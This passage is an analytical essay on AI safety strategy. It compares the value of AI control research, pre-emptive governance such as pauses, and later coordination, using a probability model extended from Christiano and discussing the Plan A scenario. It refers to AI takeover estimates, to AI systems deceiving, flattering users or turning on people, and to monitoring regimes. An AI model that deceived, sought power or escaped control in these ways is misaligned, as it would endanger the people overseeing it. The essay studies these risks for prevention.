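The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, reached a more extreme conclusion. They imagined a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her fall from higher up, so a friend shouldn't give it to her. Their argument about AI has the same form:

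1. AI will at some point cause a disaster, which they define as an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when the first disaster happens, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first disaster until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that they shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues presented this as a philosophical puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion, and considered three ways to resolve it.

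*Optimists* reject the first premise and expect safety measures to improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. Those measures would have to be extremely reliable. If an early disaster that killed 10,000 people would stop AI for good, preventing it would save lives on average only if the chance of a later disaster that killed all eight billion people were below about one in 800,000. Cappelen and colleagues doubted that safety could ever be so reliable, since it depends on fallible programmers, regulators and switches. Precision also gets harder as the target shrinks, as in darts, while destruction needs no precision. Even if AI helped defenders as much as attackers on average, a short period in which attackers were ahead could be enough for a disaster.

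*Mitigators* reject the second premise and want to soften the fall. Cappelen and colleagues thought that the same weaknesses would limit mitigation measures, and that some would also postpone the disaster. But they conceded that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because a climber can use them to climb and also grab them as she falls. Vaccines and clean indoor air seem similar, since they would reduce the harm from an engineered virus no matter how powerful the AI that designed it was.

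*Holists* object that the argument looks only at the first disaster. Cappelen and colleagues illustrated the problem with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but you should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues replied that the future of AI is less certain than the future in this example, and that losing the village might frighten the town into protecting itself.

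Their whole argument depends on that reply. A climber with a broken ankle stops climbing, but AI developers might pause for a month and carry on, in which case the early disaster would add to later ones without preventing them. Guest and colleagues suggested that Sydney did some good by making more people aware of alignment while causing little harm, and the ozone hole led quickly to a treaty. But Hiroshima killed far more than the 10,000 people in the first premise, and the Baruch Plan still failed. It is reasonable to worry that safety work hides warnings, but it would be reckless to leave systems unsafe in the hope that governments will learn the right lesson.

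### Who would do the work anyway

Nielsen's fourth premise has some support. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six universities. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing. It focused less on problems that appear once people are using a model, and there were large gaps in areas such as healthcare, finance and misinformation. One would expect this if companies mostly study what helps them launch products, though none of these gaps is as serious as the destructive technologies that worried Nielsen.

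Other figures suggest that people who worry about AI haven't ignored governance. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on the non-technical side. In 2022 the figures were 300 and 100, so the non-technical share grew from a quarter to nearly half. MIRI, once known for its technical work on alignment, now drafts treaties. Many alignment researchers also say publicly that a technical solution won't be enough. But their views on regulation don't change the effects of their work, which may still make AI easier to sell.

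Companies may soon need fewer people for some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods and data to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to users' tricks. The best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. Most of these failures are obvious problems in Dai's sense, because public tests already measured them. People who work on them are becoming easier to replace, which strengthens the case for working on problems that nobody can yet measure.

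Replaceability also weakens Nielsen's argument, because his third and fourth premises are in tension. If the market will always find people to do profitable alignment work, one researcher's decision to join or refuse a company hardly changes the pace of AI development. A researcher who joins may be wasting an opportunity to do something more useful, but that is a much milder criticism than Nielsen's. He feared, and badly hoped he was wrong, that much of the alignment staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster. To support that charge, he needs to show that they did work the companies would otherwise have done much later or not at all.

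Guest and colleagues agreed that alignment work can speed up AI. It can make models more useful, which brings in money for the next model and helps engineers build it. Its discoveries can also spill over into work on capabilities. For example, one group credited research into how neural networks work with inspiring a way for models to handle longer texts. But Guest and colleagues doubted that spillovers were a large effect, given how many people are already trying to make AI more capable. They recommended that governments and charities fund work that greatly reduces large risks relative to the usefulness it adds. Their examples included detecting unusual behaviour, discouraging systems from seeking power, and creating small, safe instances of dangerous misalignment to study. Some of their reviewers disagreed with the choice of examples, so funders can't simply rely on the list.

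Guest and colleagues also described a danger of partial success, which they called the "dangerous valley". Suppose that releasing a system would earn its developer $10 billion and give everyone else benefits worth another $10 billion. A catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, but the developer can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth. It will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, while society gains only if the chance is below 0.2%. If research cuts the risk from 20% to 5%, the developer will go ahead, and society will bear an expected loss of about $480 billion. Society can avoid this loss through further alignment work that brings the risk below 0.2%, or through a regulator with the power to refuse permission.

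They still considered alignment efforts "extremely valuable" as long as funders take such precautions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise favoured measures that reduce both misalignment and misuse, such as slowing the race between developers and requiring outside risk assessments before a release. Few of these measures reduce one danger at the expense of the other, which is a good reason to give governance more weight.

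### A task without an end

The AI researcher Stephen Casper thought that AI safety researchers focus too much on a single moment at which humanity either succeeds or fails. He argued that unless one coalition monopolizes advanced AI, which he considered unlikely, it will spread as earlier technologies did, and some of the people who have it will be reckless or malicious. Safety will then be a never-ending struggle to keep institutions working. He pointed out that the remaining danger of nuclear war is institutional, because engineers have practically solved the "alignment" of nuclear technology. Reactors reliably produce power, and bombs reliably destroy cities when their owners want them to.

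The comparison shows that a technical solution isn't enough on its own, but one may still be needed. An alignment researcher answered Casper with the example of high-security biological laboratories. Some scientists study dangerous viruses without the strictest precautions, but it was still worth inventing those precautions, and other people can work on getting laboratories to use them. Casper agreed that alignment solutions should exist. He objected that leading companies give them more attention than their usefulness justifies, and that progress on them also brings powerful AI closer and makes misuse worse.

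Another reader doubted that the struggle would be endless, arguing that smarter actors can solve most coordination problems and that today's institutional difficulties will therefore look very different once AI systems are far more competent than people. On this view, humanity's choices matter most during perhaps a few decades, and alignment matters enormously in that period. This is a version of the time-of-perils hypothesis in which AI ends the danger. The reader assumes that negotiators fail because they lack intelligence, but the Baruch Plan failed because the negotiators didn't trust each other.

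If Casper is right, each generation has to maintain adequate coordination. Christiano's q would then measure only the chance of reaching it in time for the next danger, and a society that had solved alignment would need to succeed again with each new danger. That lowers the long-run value of alignment work, but also the value of founding any particular institution. Nielsen's test for a project was whether it makes AI companies more powerful or builds up governance and defences elsewhere in society. He admitted that he struggled to pass it, because even people who work on defence increasingly need AI, and using it strengthens the companies that sell it.

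## Comparing effort on AI control with effort on institutions

Someone who wants to reduce these dangers could devote a career or a budget to AI control, to pre-emption, or to the institutions humanity will need at the later hurdle if dangerous AI comes first. Christiano's model gives the value of completely solving the control problem, which is little help to someone who can only make a solution slightly more likely. The extension below, which is not Christiano's, compares small improvements in each area.

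### What one percentage point is worth

Let c be the probability that somebody solves the control problem in time, given that humanity hasn't achieved adequate coordination before AI. Humanity can reach lasting safety by coordinating before AI. If it doesn't, somebody has to solve the control problem, and humanity then has to coordinate before the later hurdle. Its chance of lasting safety is therefore

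P1 + (1 − P1) × c × q.

Raising one of these probabilities by a percentage point, with the others fixed, adds the following number of percentage points to the total:

- **Control (c):** (1 − P1) × q, because a solution makes a lasting difference only if humanity fails to coordinate before AI and succeeds afterwards.
- **Pre-emption (P1):** 1 − cq, because early coordination makes a difference only if humanity would otherwise have failed to get past both AI and the later hurdle.
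- **Later coordination (q):** (1 − P1) × c, because it helps only if humanity is still there to coordinate.

| Case | P1 | c | q | Control | Pre-emption | Later coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds after AI | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.75 | 0.475 |
| Optimism about everything after AI | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.9 |
| Control nearly hopeless | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.975 | 0.048 |
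| Later coordination nearly hopeless | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.91 | 0.855 |

With even odds after AI, an extra point of pre-emption is worth about 1.6 times as much as an extra point of control. In the optimistic case, humanity has an 81% chance of getting past both dangers without pre-emption, so an extra point of pre-emption adds only 0.19 points to that chance. An extra point of control adds nearly five times as much.

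An extra point of control is worth more than an extra point of pre-emption only if q is greater than 1 / (1 − P1 + c). The denominator can't be more than 2, so q has to be above one half. So anyone who takes Christiano's "one half or more" to mean exactly one half should never prefer the extra point of control, however good the prospects for control are.

The value of a point of control, once somebody has it, doesn't depend on c. Pessimism about alignment does make pre-emption more valuable, and it probably means a point of control takes more work to get.

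Economists call two goods complements if having more of one makes the other more useful, like printers and ink, and substitutes if it makes the other less useful, like tea and coffee. Control and later coordination are complements, because humanity needs both to get past AI and the later hurdle. If either is certain to fail, progress on the other achieves nothing lasting, and it is usually better to improve whichever is less likely to succeed. With c at 0.9 and q at 0.1, adding a percentage point to the chance of later coordination helps nine times as much as adding one to the chance of control. Pre-emption is a substitute for both, because institutions that are ready before AI arrives can stop both the AI and the virus that follows it.

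In an online discussion about surviving the arrival of AI, one reader argued that either a complete technical solution or competent global governance would mostly be enough. In the formula, competent governance (P1 = 1) does make humanity safe, but a complete technical solution (c = 1) only raises the chance of lasting safety to P1 + (1 − P1) × q. The reader was assuming a high q, because they expected researchers at the big laboratories to be in charge of the first powerful AI and mostly trusted them to use it well. Another reader thought it was quite a gamble to rely on a lead researcher turning down nearly unlimited power.

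### Christiano's later estimates

In the 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano explained that his expected loss of 10–20% from failing to align AI already allowed for the chance that people succeed. If they were certain to fail as badly as possible, he expected the loss to be close to 100%.

He also expected AI to speed up history so much that a destructive war might come within a couple of years instead of hundreds. People at the time would see it as an AI disaster, but he saw it as a problem for the civilization that humanity becomes, which AI systems would largely run. If he is right, people today can do little about such dangers except make sure those systems are on their side, which is a good reason to put AI control first. He made an exception for dangers that arrive before AI is competent enough to help with them.

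In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that AI systems were much more likely to disempower humanity than people were to kill themselves with destructive physical technologies. That weakens the delay argument, because it suggests that humanity could survive some later hurdles without adequate coordination. In the earlier model with many hurdles, each hurdle is fatal to an uncoordinated world with probability d, and the chance of lasting safety after AI is L instead of q. Suppose P1 is 0.05, c is 0.5 and q is 0.2. If every hurdle is certain to be fatal (d is 1), a point of control is worth 0.19 and a point of pre-emption is worth 0.9. If d is only 0.1, L is about 0.71, and a point of control is worth slightly more than a point of pre-emption (0.68 compared with 0.64).

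Christiano did not think politics was unimportant, but he wrote in the same reply that refraining from building powerful AI would take a kind of geopolitical coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and cheating was less tempting. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and the response to Covid lowered his confidence.

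In 2023 he guessed that there was a 22% chance of AI takeover, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. More than half of the 46% came from causes other than AI takeover, such as wars, permanent dystopias and unwise commitments. On these figures, humanity has a 78% chance of avoiding a takeover and, if it does, about a 69% chance of avoiding the other causes. If c is 0.78, q is 0.69 and P1 is zero, a point of control is worth 0.69, a point of pre-emption 0.46 and a point of later coordination 0.78.

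Those guesses put control ahead of pre-emption, as one would expect from Christiano, but slightly behind later coordination. The comparison is rough, because the 78% includes worlds where the control problem is not real, and the other figures cover only ten years. Christiano said to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure.

### What a percentage point costs

A point of pre-emption that was worth twice as much as a point of control but cost ten times as much would be a worse use of money. Christiano recognized this in his discussion with Dai. He applied his factor of two only to control's value as a "fraction of the universe", and accepted that its value in dollars might fall much further, because the same hurdles could mean money does more good elsewhere.

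Suppose a research result would raise c by one point, and the best alternative use of $10 million would add 0.1 points of lasting safety. With P1 at 0.05 and no later hurdle, the result adds 0.95 points, so a donor should be willing to pay up to $95 million for it. If there is a later hurdle and q is one half, the result adds 0.475 points. But spending $10 million on institutions may now add 0.5 points, in which case the donor should pay at most $9.5 million for the result, a tenth of the earlier amount, even though its contribution to safety has only halved.

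Nobody has good estimates of how much effort a given amount of progress takes in either area. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges that the "tame" technical problems, such as training AI to refuse harmful requests, are probably solvable, and that the "wicked" ones are far harder. That seems to favour technical work, though he adds that people aren't doing very well even on the tame problems.

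The number of people already working in an area helps indicate how much one more could add, since the first few can usually take the easiest opportunities. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 600 technical staff, growing by an estimated 21% a year, and about 500 non-technical staff, growing by about 30%. The counts are rough because they rely on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and intuition. One reader noticed that the estimates for past years kept being revised upward and suspected that the current ones were too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

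The non-technical total is also a poor measure of effort on pre-emption. It includes 50 people at the European AI Office, for example, who mostly regulate AI that companies are allowed to build. The three groups on the list that most clearly campaign for a halt, PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI, had about 35 people between them. The people working on later coordination are even harder to count, because many are diplomats, weapons inspectors and public health officials who don't appear on lists of AI safety organizations.

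Suppose that each doubling of an area's staff raises its probability by a fixed number of points, and that doubling the 600 technical staff would raise c by ten points. Then, given even odds after AI, one more campaigner would do as much good as one more technical worker if doubling the 35 campaigners raised P1 by only about 0.4 points. This is a strong argument for pre-emption if governments respond to campaigners at all. It fails if P1 depends almost entirely on a few leaders and on events that nobody can arrange.

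### Work that changes more than one term

The formula treats the three probabilities as separate, but a pause that ends before humanity achieves adequate coordination could raise both c and q without counting as pre-emption. If P1 stays at 0.05 while c rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and q from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance of lasting safety rises from 29% to 51%.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) proposes a pause of roughly this kind. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the aim was to spread the most dangerous stage of development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In the mid-2030s, developers stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, keep it in heavily guarded data centres, and use it to work on alignment.

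Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, discussed its odds in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He and his co-authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. He thought alignment was probably solvable with enough time, but that on the present path AI systems were more likely than not to turn on people. By his estimates, Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from below 50% to about 85%, so each extra percentage point of probability that governments adopt it would raise that chance by at least 0.35 points.

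Plan A could also raise q directly. In Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones that everyone could monitor, partly to stop anyone from using the technology behind a cancer cure to make a bioweapon or mirror life. Inspectors who began by counting chips would then also be helping to clear the later hurdle. Around 2040, if researchers were very sure that the AI systems were aligned, governments would give those systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continued to make policy. Solving the control problem would then be a way to achieve later coordination, but only if people were willing to hand over that much power.

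Alexander gives several reasons not to wait too long. Agreements tend to collapse. The plan predicts that inspectors will find 98.5% of the world's AI chips, but a government that hid the remaining 1.5% could build a decisive lead in somewhat more than a decade. As alignment work makes AI safer, the cumulative danger from nuclear war and engineered pandemics keeps growing until it exceeds the danger from AI.

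If the odds after AI are even, a year's delay that raises c by three percentage points raises the chance of lasting safety by about 1.4 points. If other dangers have a 1% chance of destroying civilization during that year, the delay also lowers that chance by about 0.3 points. Waiting is clearly worthwhile at first. But researchers will probably learn less each year, and humanity has more to lose once its prospects have improved, so eventually it should stop waiting.

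A badly timed pause can be worse than no pause at all. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that a well-run five-year slowdown might reduce the risk of an AI takeover far more than a ten-year one that begins while AI is still weak. Researchers would spend most of the longer slowdown studying systems unlike the dangerous ones, and governments might use up their political will and their lead over rivals before they needed them most.

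Some links run the other way, since control work could lower P1 by reassuring governments or by bringing dangerous AI closer.

### Who puts what first

| Emphasis | Usual beliefs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | P1 is low and hard to raise, q is fairly high, and research can raise c | Governments keep failing to handle dangers created by obedient AI |
| Pre-emption | c is very low and research won't raise it in time | Alignment methods keep working as AI becomes far more capable |
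| Institutions and defence | q is low, and companies will raise c without much help | Companies keep selling AI that they have failed to align |

Christiano is the clearest example of someone who puts control first. He expects aligned AI to make the world safer without anybody using it to seize power. In his 2022 reply, he wrote that it could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and take up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. These effects could raise c further and would also help humanity survive until it coordinates.

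MIRI puts pre-emption first. Its paper *The Problem* calls human extinction "the default outcome" unless governments halt development. That puts c close to zero in the formula, so a point of pre-emption is worth almost a full point. Some readers of *AI 2040* were equally pessimistic and thought Plan A was too short. One suspected that people are further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and wanted to use the extra decades to make people more intelligent. Kokotajlo replied that more intelligent people might race to superintelligence faster, but he still considered a longer shutdown a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

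Another argument for pre-emption is that fewer things have to go right. According to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared four possible futures and preferred "Off Switch and Halt", which depends on the fewest conditions. Counting conditions is a sensible way to compare plans when nobody knows the odds, but a plan with fewer conditions isn't always more likely to work. If P1 is 0.05 and c and q are both 0.5, the route that needs two successes has a 25% chance of working and the route that needs one has a 5% chance.

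Nielsen puts institutions and defence first, and a low q makes control less valuable. But a point of later coordination is worth (1 − P1) × c, so his emphasis makes most sense if companies are likely to solve the control problem for commercial reasons. Someone who shares his fears about institutions and expects alignment to fail should probably work on pre-emption instead.

The formula undervalues defence because it treats a failure of control as certainly fatal. Measures such as clean indoor air and secure software might give humanity some chance of surviving such a failure. That chance is probably small against a superintelligence, but it could be considerable against the first dangerous systems. *Set Sail For Fail?* suggests that resilience might be more tractable than alignment, and recommends building a world that can contain hostile AI as well as trying to make AI friendly.

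Many people in the field prefer to work on both. Holden Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023) recommends alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and better information security. Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, favoured measures that help a little even if they go only slightly well, and that can help even if people badly neglect the other measures. The standards he proposed could begin as voluntary, easily gamed promises by a few companies. Governments might later turn them into law, and the United States might enforce them abroad through sanctions or cyberattacks.

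Karnofsky's measures can help independently because his aim was to avoid an AI takeover. For lasting safety, control and later coordination are complements, so a donor with enough money to change the whole field should care about the balance between them. One person can't change that balance much, and Karnofsky thought most people could reasonably choose by personal fit. The formula gives this view some support. With even odds after AI, the values of the three kinds of work differ by a factor of only 1.6, while a talented mathematician might easily be ten times as good at alignment research as at negotiating treaties.
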